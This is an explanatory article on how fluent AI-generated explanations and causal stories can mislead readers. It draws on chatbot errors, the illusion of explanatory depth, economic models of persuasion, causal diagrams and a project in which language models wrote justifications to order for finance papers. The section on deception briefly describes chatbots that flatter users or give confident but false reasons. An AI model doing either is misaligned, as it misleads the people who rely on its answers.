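# How AI-generated explanations and causal stories can mislead people

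## What explanations and causal stories do to a listener's beliefs

An AI-generated explanation is the set of reasons a language model (a text-generating AI system, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini) gives for an answer. People judge a claim partly by the reasons given for it, and a language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer as well as a right one. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how these reasons change what readers accept, and when they mislead.

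In early 2026, people online shared a question about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car itself has to be at the car wash, as Jo (2026) points out in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. Chatbots often answered "walk". *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces replies from Gemini and DeepSeek to a 50-metre version, each with a numbered list of reasons. One reply called such a short drive inefficient, and the other made an exception only for people who have trouble walking. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it* quotes another reply that said starting the car and finding a parking spot would take longer than the walk.

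Each of these reasons is good, but for a different errand. Almost any adult notices this because they have a mental model of a car wash, in which the car is under the brushes. A mental model is a working picture of how something operates, which people use to explain and predict.

People often ask chatbots about things of which they have no such picture. The charity Pancreatic Cancer UK reports in *How to use AI safely* that it has seen both ChatGPT and Gemini advise people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods and dairy, the opposite of what dietitians advise. Eating less fat sounds sensible for almost any illness, and a newly diagnosed patient knows little that would contradict it. The tone of the answer doesn't give much warning either. Mahmud Omar, a research scientist at Mount Sinai, said in Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* that an unsure doctor will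 hedge or order another test, whereas a language model gives wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) uses "explanation" loosely, in its everyday sense, to mean the way one person conveys to others their account of what causes something. Whether a language model has an account to convey is an open question, so here the word covers any text that offers reasons or causes for a claim. A causal story is an explanation that arranges known facts as causes and effects.

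Reliance is how often a person follows an AI system's advice, and overreliance is following the advice when it is wrong. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem doctors may* describes a serious case of overreliance. A 60-year-old man asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and ended up in hospital with hallucinations and paranoia from bromide poisoning. His doctors could not see the conversation, so we can't tell what part any explanation played.

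Discernment is the gap between how often a person follows correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Suppose a woman follows 90% of a system's correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones, so her discernment is 20 percentage points. If adding explanations raises those figures to 95% and 85%, she relies on the system more, but her discernment falls to 10 points. Increased reliance alone is therefore not evidence that explanations helped.

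### Three ways of being misled

The simplest way to mislead someone is to give reasons for a false claim. In their study *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues imagine a reader who sees a headline saying that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The reader is sceptical, finds little reporting on it, and asks an AI assistant. The assistant answers that lyophilisation (freeze-drying) and chromatography (a way of separating mixtures) give off carbon monoxide as a by-product and so make warming worse. Vaccine makers do use both processes, but there is no evidence that they emit significant amounts of greenhouse gases. A reader who looks up the terms will find that they are real, and may come away more convinced.

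Unlike the vaccine headline, which a fact-checker could refute, a causal story can mislead even when every fact in it is true. Shiffrin and colleagues cite an example that the astronomer Simon Newcomb discussed in 1886. Fever was more common where people took more quinine, so someone could conclude that quinine causes fever. In fact, people in feverish regions took quinine because of the fever. Checking the figures again would not expose the mistake, because we would expect the same figures under either story. Economists who study persuasion call the probability of the known facts under a story its "fit". To see the mistake, the listener has to think of the rival story or hear it from someone else.

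An AI system can also give a correct answer with a false account of how it reached it. Shiffrin and colleagues give a human example from Stigler's historical work. In the 1690s, someone asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He calculated the right answer, but his verbal explanation of why it was right was wrong, and would have picked the wrong outcome on slight variants of the problem. The explanation would have misled only readers who trusted Newton's authority and applied it to one of those variants. Likewise, a chatbot's stated reasons can mislead someone who uses them to judge what the chatbot attends to and, from that, which of its later answers to trust.

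Overreliance and discernment both measure whether a person followed right or wrong advice, so they suit cases where a false claim comes with reasons. They don't detect the error when a person accepts a correct answer along with a false account of where it came from, because that person scores perfectly on both.

All of these cases involve more than an incomplete explanation. Shiffrin and colleagues argue that scientists mostly believe they understand more than they do, because every causal account of a complicated world leaves things out. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, doubts that this amounts to an illusion, since a scientist can treat every explanation as provisional. That seems fair, and it matters for chatbots too. An explanation that omits detail misleads only if the listener ends up with a false belief, such as the belief that nothing important is missing.

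### Why weak reasons persuade

People are poorly placed to notice what an explanation leaves out. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes ordinary explanatory knowledge as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and says most people overestimate it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how Rozenblit and Keil first measured it. Participants learned a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, and rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener, worked. They then wrote a step-by-step causal account of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Ratings dropped once people had tried to explain. The overestimate was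 larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals.

The effect is moderate (a later estimate from two of the original studies put it at about half a standard deviation), and other researchers have found it in experts, in children, and in people's understanding of what a proposed policy would do. Its cause is less settled. The traditional account is that people recognise the general pattern of how a thing behaves and mistake that for knowledge of the details. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. For example, someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Neither idea easily explains why graduates overestimate their understanding of their own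 subject but not of everyday devices, a result that Gaviria and Corredor cite from Fisher and Keil. Gaviria and Corredor suspected that people claim more understanding where they feel they ought to have it, especially when mentally busy. In their experiment with 262 students and events from national history, neither factor had a direct effect. Only a later exploratory analysis linked the illusion to poor performance on the memory tasks that kept the students busy.

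People who overestimate their own knowledge are plausibly also more likely to accept someone else's reasons, though this is a further inference. A listener who is unaware of a gap in their mental model has nothing to test a new explanation against and no particular urge to look. People also make up for limited knowledge by relying on what others know, as Keil (2003) observes in *Folkscience*, and they could do very little otherwise. Shiffrin and colleagues list several errors that this reliance invites. People tend to assume that whoever gave them an explanation understands the matter well and has explained it correctly and completely. Attending to one relation makes its causal link look stronger than it is, partly because it is hard to imagine a third cause that nobody has mentioned. Receiving an explanation can also make people overestimate their knowledge further. *Misconceptions in Physics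 Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners who have just watched something being explained seem especially prone to overrate how much they understood.

The best-known evidence that a reason without content can influence people comes from an experiment at a photocopier. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people at a university library in New York just as each was about to pay for copies, and asked to use the machine first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a reason, either "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, or "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and as large if the experimenter had more.

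| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 people | 42% of 24 people |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of granting a favour when they are given a reason, and consider what the reason says only when the favour takes some effort.

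The study has been cited more than 1,500 times but has rather little data. The difference between 60% and 93% amounts to five people. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, puts the standard error of that difference at 14 percentage points and notes that small studies with many possible comparisons tend to produce a large difference somewhere. When small and large favours are pooled, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given the empty reason and 62.5% when given the real one. The empty reason's advantage of 12.5 points then has a standard error of about 11. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis.

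In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes reported four further studies in the same style, three of them at copying machines, which did not reproduce the result. People complied less when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the content. The replication was only partial, since the wording differed from the original. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the lesson later writers drew. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, for example, described the original experiment as showing that almost anything in the form of an explanation got a yes.

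An empty reason may sometimes help with a trivial request, but this evidence leaves even that uncertain. Letting a stranger go first at a photocopier is also very different from believing a claim about vaccines or diet. The gaps in people's mental models are a better reason to expect weak explanations to persuade. They also suggest that the weak explanations to worry about are those whose content sounds right to someone who cannot check it.

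### The case for explainable AI, and what free text changes

Computer scientists wanted AI systems to give explanations long before chatbots became common. Danry and colleagues describe explainable AI as a field that set out to help people understand how a system reaches its output internally. Many of its older displays listed features with their weights. For example, a program that scores loan applications might show the applicant's income, debts and payment history, each with a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. Some methods get these numbers by changing one input at a time and recording how the score changes. The result can be crude, but it comes from measuring the program.

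A language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the answer. The explanation also reads differently from a list of weights, which looks like an instrument reading and which many people will find hard to use. A paragraph reads like the reasons a knowledgeable person would give, and it can include mechanisms, authorities and facts from far outside the case. For example, a chatbot's explanation of a loan decision might easily include a causal story about the economy, which a list of weights would not.

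People had reasonable hopes for explainable AI. If they could see a system's reasons, they would have better cause to trust it, and they could catch it using reasons it should not use, such as an applicant's ethnicity. Overseers would reject verdicts based on bad reasons and keep the others, so they would get better at telling good verdicts from bad ones. Danry and colleagues report a common belief that explanations always make AI systems more transparent, trustworthy and fair.

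The argument holds only if the explanation gives the system's real grounds and the person is able and willing to check them. Free-text explanations may not give the real grounds. Because of the illusion of explanatory depth, people may also be unable or unwilling to check them, even when the explanation is perfectly faithful.

### Deception and honest error

In research on this subject, a deceptive explanation is an argument that a true statement is false or that a false one is true. The argument may be logically valid or only appear to be, and the term applies whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Danry and colleagues trace such explanations to two sources. Some are accidental, as when a language model makes up a fact (a "hallucination") or reasons badly. A model may also show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, which training on human feedback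 can encourage. Other deceptive explanations are deliberate, as when a propagandist or a maker of viral videos uses a language model to produce them.

A reader may see the same words whether a false explanation is a mistake or a lie, so the two may have the same effect. But they call for different remedies and will occur at different rates. Most experiments on this subject cannot measure those rates, because the researchers choose the false verdict themselves and have a language model argue for it. These experiments measure how false reasons affect readers. How often ordinary users encounter such reasons depends on how often the systems err and on who is using them to deceive.

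## How a story that fits known facts can mislead

People who want to persuade often use a story like the one about quinine, in which every fact is true. A presidential candidate who has done badly in the Iowa caucuses may tell donors that New Hampshire is the state that really picks presidents. The donors already know the Iowa result, and the candidate gives them only a way of reading it. Economists call this model persuasion: changing someone's beliefs by offering a new interpretation of facts they already have, without adding any. ("Model" here means the interpretation and has nothing to do with language models.)

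Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, worked out how far a speaker can shift a listener's beliefs in this way. Earlier economic theories of persuasion mostly dealt with what a speaker discloses or hides. In their theory, the speaker hides nothing, but the listener can still end up worse off than if nobody had spoken. Their 2019 working paper of the same title gives the proofs and many extensions.

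### The adoption rule

The listener wants to know which of several possible states of the world is true, for instance whether a treatment works. Before considering the facts at issue, he gives each state a probability, called his prior belief. He and the speaker then see the same facts, h. An interpretation is a rule that gives the probability of h in each possible state. The listener already has a default interpretation, d, and the speaker proposes another, m.

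The listener compares d and m by their fit, with the probability of h averaged over his prior beliefs. With two states, the fit of m is

(prior that the treatment works) × (probability of h if it works, according to m) + (prior that it does not) × (probability of h if it does not, according to m).

He adopts m if it fits at least as well as d. Otherwise he keeps d. Then he updates by Bayes' rule, using whichever interpretation he has settled on:

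new belief that the treatment works = prior × (probability of h if it works) ÷ fit.

Suppose a man with back pain thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a new treatment works. He hears that his neighbour took it and her pain was gone within a month. Back pain often clears up by itself, so he thinks this would happen with probability 0.7 if the treatment works and 0.45 if it doesn't. His default interpretation has a fit of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.5, and his belief that the treatment works rises to 0.2 × 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 0.28.

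A salesman who wants to raise that belief further has to explain what the neighbour's recovery means. Asserting that most such treatments work won't persuade the listener, who changes his mind only in response to h.

### The limit on persuasion

Bayes' rule and the adoption rule together put a ceiling on what the salesman can achieve. No interpretation can give the facts a probability above 1, so the top of the fraction in Bayes' rule can never exceed the prior. The listener also rejects any m that fits worse than d, so the bottom of the fraction can never be smaller than the fit of d. Therefore

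belief in a state after persuasion ≤ prior belief in that state ÷ fit of d.

If the listener is willing to consider any interpretation at all, the speaker can also reach every set of beliefs that respects this ceiling.

In the back pain example, the ceiling is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. The man would be easier to persuade if the neighbour's pain had gone by the next morning, because he would find such a quick recovery harder to explain.

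| | Pain gone within a month | Pain gone by next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Default: probability if the treatment works | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Default: probability if it does not | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Fit of the default | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Belief without a salesman | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Salesman's best story: probability if it works | 1 | 1 |
| Salesman's best story: probability if it does not | 0.375 | 0.0625 |
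| Belief after persuasion | 0.40 | 0.80 |

To reach 0.8, the salesman says that the treatment always clears the pain overnight when it works, and that pain like this almost never goes away so fast otherwise. This story fits as well as the default, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.25. The theory assumes that when two stories fit equally well, the listener accepts the speaker's.

The salesman could go further and say that such a recovery is impossible unless the treatment works. If the man accepted this, he would be certain that it works. But the story's fit is only 0.2, because it makes the recovery depend entirely on the treatment working, which the man thinks is unlikely. His own interpretation explains the recovery better, so he finds the salesman's story too good to be true.

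Schwartzstein and Sunderam call this the trade-off between fit and movement. They measure movement by the largest factor by which any state's probability rises, and prove that the highest fit a story can have is 1 divided by that factor. A story that raises a belief from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies it by four, so its fit can be at most 0.25. The trade-off exists because facts that fit a story well are unsurprising under it, and unsurprising facts give little reason to change one's mind.

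A speaker therefore has an easier job when the audience already leans his way. The man starts out 0.8 confident that the treatment does not work, and a sceptic could in principle make him certain of it by saying that people for whom the treatment works always feel worse for the first month, so the neighbour's quick recovery proves that it failed. That story has a fit of 0.8 and easily beats the default, but it is rather silly, and most people would refuse to consider it. The theory allows for this by restricting the interpretations a listener will entertain, but somebody has to choose the restriction in each case. The ceiling describes what a speaker could achieve with a completely open-minded listener, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam agree that such a listener is unrealistic.

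### Why the true interpretation can lose

The ceiling depends on how well the default interpretation fits the known facts, not on whether it is true. A listener who starts with the true interpretation can therefore have little protection, because a true interpretation may fit those facts badly.

A correct explanation fits the known facts poorly whenever chance plays a large part. In ten tosses of a fair coin, any exact sequence of heads and tails has a probability of about 0.1%. The correct explanation, that the coin is fair, therefore gives the observed sequence a very low probability. Someone who has seen the results can always think of a story that makes them more probable.

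Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of an investor judging an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. In truth, all five startups had the same unknown chance of success, and the investor initially believes this. Before seeing the record, he considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, and afterwards he gives the sixth startup a 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur's backer then suggests that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. This raises the investor's estimate to 80%. The record has a probability of 1.7% under the true interpretation and 8.3% under the backer's, so an investor who chooses the interpretation that better fits the record will abandon the true one. If the investor were open to any interpretation, the backer could raise his estimate to 99%.

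The backer had the advantage of seeing the record before he chose where to put the break. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find the same advantage in the management book *Good to Great* (2001). Its author, Jim Collins, picked 11 companies with 15 years of exceptional stock-market returns and looked for what set them apart. Over the 30 years of returns he studied, a story in which the companies changed halfway through makes the figures eight times as probable as one in which their average performance never changed. In the nearly two decades after publication, the same companies did slightly worse than the market. Once those years are included, the story of a change fits 25% worse than the story of no change, and the companies may have been lucky.

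More facts may not help the listener either. In simulations with coin tosses, the persuader could say only that the most recent tosses were the ones that mattered. Longer records left listeners further from the truth because they contained more favourable stretches to point to. Evidence that the listener will interpret in only one way does help. For example, a candidate's friends and enemies can reinterpret much of a long political career, but they can't explain away the fact that a would-be American president is 29 and so too young for the office. With enough evidence of this kind, the persuader eventually loses all influence over what the listener believes.

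Telling people the truth may not be enough to keep a story from misleading them. Fund advertisements carry the warning that past performance does not predict future results. This is roughly right, but it doesn't explain why a particular fund had several good years. An investor may believe the warning in general and still prefer a story about this fund.

### Rival persuaders

A second speaker does not necessarily correct the first. In the overnight version of the back pain example, suppose a rival wants the man to skip the treatment. The rival needs a story that fits the recovery better than the salesman's, and the best available is that pain like this always goes by the next morning, treated or not. This story gives the recovery a probability of 1 in both states, so no other story can fit better. If the man accepts it, he learns nothing from his recovery, and his belief goes back to 0.2.

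Any interpretation that fits perfectly has this effect, because it must give the facts a probability of 1 in every state the listener thinks possible. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if at least one speaker wants the listener's belief to be higher, another wants it to be lower, and the listener is open to every interpretation, the belief can settle only at the prior. The rival has stopped the salesman from misleading the man, but has also stopped the man from learning from the neighbour's recovery, which was real evidence and would have raised his belief to 0.36 if both speakers had kept quiet. Similarly, a jury that hears two skilled lawyers reinterpret all the evidence would reach the verdict it favoured before hearing any.

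This result can fail in several ways. If the listener will consider only some interpretations, competition moves him only part of the way towards his prior. If he has time to absorb one speaker's account before hearing another's, the first may keep an advantage. If all the speakers want him to hold the same belief, none of them has a reason to offer the neutral story.

Telling the truth can also put an adviser at a disadvantage. An adviser who wants the investor to end up at the correct 57% could describe the entrepreneur's record truthfully, or she could tell an untrue story that leads to the same belief and fits the record 29 times better. An optimistic backer could then raise the investor's belief to at most 76% after the untrue story, compared with 99% after the truthful one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that a climate scientist who feels obliged to mention that some variation in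 temperature is noise may be at a disadvantage for the same reason.

### One story for everyone, or one for each

How far a story can persuade a listener depends on the listener's prior beliefs and default interpretation of the facts, so a story that works on one person may fail on another. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a broker who wants two people, Pat and Oscar, to invest in a fund that had high returns last year. Each will invest if he thinks the fund is at least 50% likely to be good.

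Pat initially gives the fund a 20% chance of being good. He believes a good fund has high returns in 75% of years and a bad one in 25%, so his default explanation has a fit of 35%, meaning it gave last year's high returns a 35% chance. Those returns raise his estimate to 43%, just short of what he would need to invest. Oscar starts at 40% but thinks he can learn nothing from last year's returns, because any fund, good or bad, had a 64% chance of doing well.

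The broker could persuade either Pat or Oscar alone to invest. She would tell each of them that a good fund is certain to have high returns, but she would need to give them different figures for how often a bad fund does. Pat will invest only if the figure is 25% or less, since otherwise high returns don't tell him enough. Oscar needs a figure of at least 40%, because anything lower makes last year's returns more surprising than he already finds them, and he sticks with his default explanation. No single figure persuades both. If she publishes the version that suits Oscar, Pat accepts it too, and his belief that the fund is good falls to 38%, which makes him even less inclined to invest than before.

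With private messages, the broker can tell each man a different version and persuade both to invest. This helps because Pat and Oscar differ in both their priors and their defaults. If they shared either one, and each could still be persuaded alone, a single public story would persuade both.

### Advisers and investors in the laboratory

All of this depends on people preferring the interpretation that fits the known facts better. *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) describes an experiment based on that assumption. Each pair of participants, an investor and an adviser, saw whether an imaginary company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that its chief executive had changed once during that time and that the chance of success was constant under each one. The investor had to estimate the chance of success under the current chief executive, and a more accurate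 estimate gave him a better chance of a £3.75 bonus. Before answering, he received a message from the adviser stating when the change had happened and the success rates before and after it.

The investor's pay depended only on the last of these numbers. The other two served as the explanation. A third of the advisers gained if the investor's estimate was high, a third if it was low, and a third if it was accurate. Investors knew this but didn't know which kind of adviser they had. Advisers could say whatever they liked.

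In March 2022, 180 advisers and 180 investors played ten rounds in which the adviser knew the true numbers. In June 2023, another 360 people played a version in which the adviser knew only what the investor knew. In both versions, advisers moved investors' estimates in the direction that paid the advisers. The 2023 result is more informative, because a fully strategic investor would ignore an adviser who has no extra information and may want to mislead him. But it doesn't yet show that investors were persuaded by how well the adviser's story fit the facts. An investor who finds ten years of results hard to read might move his estimate towards any number he has just seen.

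To isolate the effect of fit, Barron and Fries added five rounds in which the investor received one message from the human adviser and one from a computer, and chose the one he thought was closer to the truth. In four of these rounds, the computer always stated the correct current success rate, and its explanation was either the best-fitting one for that rate or a random one. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's message when the computer's explanation was the best-fitting one than when it was random (standard error 2.4 points, 720 choices). Since the computer stated the correct rate in both cases, the fit of its explanation must have made the difference.

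Fit clearly matters, but 7.8 points is a small effect for a theory that predicts investors will always choose the better-fitting story. This may be partly because the human advisers saw the computer's message before writing their own. When the computer's story fitted well, the advisers made their own fit better, which would have kept some investors they would otherwise have lost. Their claims also became less biased, as the theory predicts, although that estimate was only about twice its standard error. Investors also made mistakes, sometimes choosing a story that fitted slightly worse.

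Advisers seem to understand the trade-off without being taught it. In an example from Barron and Fries, the true success rate was 66% until the change after year 6 and 50% from then on. An adviser who wants a high estimate might move the change back to year 3, which credits the new chief executive with several good years, and then claim rates of 33% before and 72% after. On average, the advisers who wanted a high estimate overstated the current rate and understated the old one, and those who wanted a low estimate did the reverse.

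In the remaining round with two messages, the computer's message gave the whole truth, and investors still chose the human's story 49% of the time. But some of those stories were honest attempts, since a third of the human advisers did best when the investor was accurate. Investors who couldn't tell the true message from the other would also choose the human's story about half the time, and with only ten years of results, they may have had little basis for telling them apart.

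Barron and Fries also tried three ways of protecting investors, and none of them brought the average investor closer to the truth. In one, investors learned in every round what their adviser stood to gain. In another, they worked out their own account of the company's record before they saw the adviser's, which should have given them a better default to compare it with. The failure of disclosure is surprising because advisers in that version knew the true numbers, so an investor who learned that his adviser gained from accuracy could just copy the answer. Either investors did not do this, or they lost as much with the other advisers as they gained here. In *Narrative Persuasion 3*, Barron and Fries (2025) registered a follow-up that repeats both protections with advisers who know no more than the investors.

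The setting was narrow. Each story consisted of three numbers about an invented company, and the participants were online volunteers playing for a few pounds. The advisers were people rather than AI systems, and they could not use the vivid detail or technical vocabulary that a written explanation can include.

### Supplied and home-made causal stories

In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2025) studied stories about what causes what. A 2023 version of the paper uses the example of parents deciding whether to ban their children from social media. Children who use it more are more often depressed. One story is that social media causes depression, so a ban should help. Another is that depression leads children to use social media, so a ban would cut their use without reducing their depression. As with quinine and fever, both stories can fit the known link equally well.

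In one set of treatments, Charles and Kendall gave participants causal stories, some of them false, about data generated in various ways. The stories affected participants' decisions in ways that they would not have affected a fully rational person's. Responses also varied considerably because many participants had built their own causal accounts. In another set, participants looked at a dataset and wrote advice for later participants. They came up with causal stories on their own, and according to the 2022 abstract, these stories misled both their writers and their readers.

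This conflicts with Schwartzstein and Sunderam's assumption that listeners can judge stories but not invent them, much as an audience can tell whether a joke is funny without being able to write one. If people do invent their own, then before any persuader arrives, their default interpretation may already be a false story that fits the facts well. A well-fitting default should limit how far a persuader can move the listener, but it does not make the listener any more likely to be right. A sincere adviser can also pass on a false story that she believes.

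Charles and Kendall found that a behavioural theory predicted most of the decisions, but not those people made when they faced several stories that recommended different actions. The laboratory evidence for the theory is therefore weakest for competing stories, even though its boldest claims are about them.

### What a less trusting listener would do

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, the listener ignores who is speaking and why. They defend this with evidence that people react too little to a speaker's incentives, and the failure of disclosure in Barron and Fries's experiment also suggests this. They also consider a suspicious listener, who marks down the fit of any story that serves the speaker's interests. This suspicion limits the damage from false stories, but the listener also learns less from true ones. If the man with back pain takes a quarter off the fit of the salesman's story,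 the ceiling in the overnight case drops from 0.8 to 0.6. If he takes off more than three quarters, he will never believe the salesman, even when the salesman has a selfish reason to give a true account.

Listeners may also dislike complicated stories. Someone who considers an elaborate account half as plausible as his default, before comparing it with the facts, will want it to fit twice as well, which cuts the ceiling from 0.8 to 0.4. Even without this dislike, the adoption rule does not always favour complicated stories. After an entrepreneur has failed twice, the story that each startup had its own separate chance of success has a fit of 1/4, while the simpler story of one shared chance has a fit of 1/3. A vague story fits less well because it gives some probability to outcomes that did not happen, while even a contrived story fits perfectly if it specifies exactly what did happen.

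Some people may average interpretations instead of choosing one, giving more weight to the one that fits better. If the man with back pain does this, the highest belief the salesman can produce in the overnight case falls from 0.80 to 0.64, because the man never quite abandons his default. For recovery within a month, it rises from 0.40 to 0.49, because a story he would otherwise have rejected now gets some weight. Averaging therefore makes people harder to persuade about surprising facts but easier to persuade about ordinary ones.

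The most serious objection is that a sensible listener would notice that the speaker had made up the story after seeing the facts. If the failures had come in different years, the entrepreneur's backer would have put the break somewhere else, and an investor who realised this would not be impressed by how well the story fits. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's main results depend on listeners missing this. They relax their assumptions about suspicion and averaging, but never this one. They note that even social scientists have been slow to guard against the same mistake in their own work, and that experimental economists only recently began registering their hypotheses in advance. Aina's *Tailored Stories* analyses persuaders who must offer their interpretations without knowing what the listener will observe.

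It is hard to say how much of this ordinary people notice. The investors in Barron and Fries's study knew that their advisers had seen the company's record and could claim anything about it, yet many were still swayed. *Experiment on Narratives and Information in Persuasion*, a trial registered at UC San Diego, varies both what the sender knows and whether the sender gives a bare recommendation or an elaborate explanation. The trial is due to run until the end of 2026 and should help show whether the story itself sways people.

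## How language models produce many causal stories for one pattern

Two causal stories can fit the same facts equally well, so fit gives a listener no reason to prefer either. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they exercise, sleep well and are usually in a good mood. Half sleep well, and of those, 80% exercise and 80% are usually in a good mood. Among the bad sleepers, both figures are 20%. Within each group, exercise and mood are unrelated.

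| | Exercise, good mood | Exercise, low mood | No exercise, good mood | No exercise, low mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep well | 320 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Sleep badly | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 |

In the whole survey, 68% of people who exercise are in a good mood, compared with 32% of people who don't. One story is that exercise helps people sleep and good sleep lifts their mood. Another is that good sleep gives people the energy to exercise and also lifts their mood, while exercise itself does nothing. Researchers draw such stories as causal diagrams, with an arrow from each cause to its effect:

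- exercise → sleep → mood
- exercise ← sleep → mood

Both diagrams produce every number in the table. If exercise comes first, 400 of the 500 people who exercise sleep well, and 320 of those 400 are in a good mood. If sleep comes first, 400 of the 500 good sleepers exercise, and again 320 of those 400 are in a good mood.

The stories imply different results if a campaign got everyone to exercise. If exercise improves sleep, 80% of people would sleep well, and the share in a good mood would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If good sleep instead leads people to exercise, the campaign would leave sleep unchanged, and the share would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%, the same as before.

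Surveying more people would not show which diagram is right. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) uses Verma and Pearl's 1990 proof that two diagrams can fit exactly the same data if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider is a variable with arrows from two causes that have no link to each other. Neither diagram above has one. If exercise and mood were separate causes of sleep, sleep would be a collider, but exercise and mood would then be unrelated overall, which the survey rules out. To choose between the two remaining stories, researchers could assign people to exercise at random and see whether their mood improves.

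### What it takes to convince a sceptic

Burkovskaya and Starkov ask what a speaker must reveal to convince someone that one thing causes another. Their speaker cannot falsify data but can choose which variables to mention. A naive listener accepts any causal diagram that the data don't contradict, so the speaker needs only a correlation. A sceptical listener accepts that X causes Y only if it does so in every diagram of the mentioned variables that fits the data. The sceptic would therefore reject both stories about exercise.

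To persuade the sceptic, the speaker has to mention another factor. Burkovskaya and Starkov imagine that an MBA does not raise pay, but that people with more ability or better social skills are more likely to take one and also earn more. A business school that wants to convince an employee that the degree raises pay tells him about job experience, which does raise pay and is unrelated to having an MBA. Among people on the same pay, however, those with less experience are more likely to have an MBA, because they probably have more ability.

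Nobody has mentioned ability to the employee. Only one causal diagram of MBAs, experience and pay fits what he sees, and it shows both MBAs and experience raising pay. He correctly rules out the possibility that high pay leads people to take MBAs, but he still ends up with a false belief.

His employer will find it much harder to correct him. If she tells him that ability affects both who gets an MBA and how much they earn, he can check and find that MBA holders still earn more than equally able people without the degree. The remaining gap is due to social skills, but she hasn't mentioned those, so he goes on believing that the MBA raises pay. To remove the link between MBAs and pay, she has to reveal every common cause of the two, and there may be many.

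The sceptic has some protection. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that no choice of variables can convince him that a true causal relation runs the other way. If high pay led people to take MBAs, the business school could not persuade him that MBAs raise pay. The speaker also cannot always find a suitable variable to mention.

The theory assumes that this listener considers only the causes someone has mentioned, so he is less sceptical than he sounds. A reader who asked whether talented people are more likely to take MBAs would not fall for the school's story. But unmentioned causes are hard to think of, so the assumption isn't absurd. The theory also assumes that the listener can see the exact relationships among all the variables he knows about, which real readers rarely can.

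Burkovskaya and Starkov's theory is not about AI, but a language model can list possible causes of higher pay in seconds, which would help both the business school and the employer. The school needs to find only one suitable variable, while the employer needs all the common causes.

### Hundreds of finance papers with reasons made to order

Finance researchers search company accounts for figures that predict which shares will do well, and then try to explain why those figures predict returns. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, automated both steps. They combined items from company accounts to make 31,460 candidate signals. After removing duplicates and signals with too few companies or less than 30 years of data, they had 17,074 to test.

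| Requirement, added in order | Signals left |
|---|---|
| Predicts returns with shares sorted into ten groups | 7,102 |
| Still does so with five groups | 1,249 |
| Still does so with group boundaries based on New York Stock Exchange companies | 808 |
| Still does so when larger companies count for more | 640 |
| Still does so after adjusting for six known influences on returns | 183 |
| Holds up against more than 200 published predictors | 96 |

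Up to this point, Novy-Marx and Velikov used ordinary statistics. Software then wrote a standard report on each of the 96 signals, and a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, named each signal. For example, it called the ratio of current assets to a measure of earnings "Operating Liquidity Margin". Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned each report into three complete academic papers, each with about 300 words giving a different theoretical justification for why the signal should predict returns. They list the 288 papers under the author name "I. M. Harking".

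The justifications for a single signal often came from rival schools of thought. For example, one paper might attribute the higher returns on certain shares to their greater risk, and another to investors misreading the accounts and underpricing the shares. The difference matters to an investor because extra returns that compensate for risk should last, while those that come from a mistake may disappear once people notice it.

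The search and the standard reports took about a day of computing. Novy-Marx and Velikov say in an online summary, also called *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, that each paper then took less than a minute to write.

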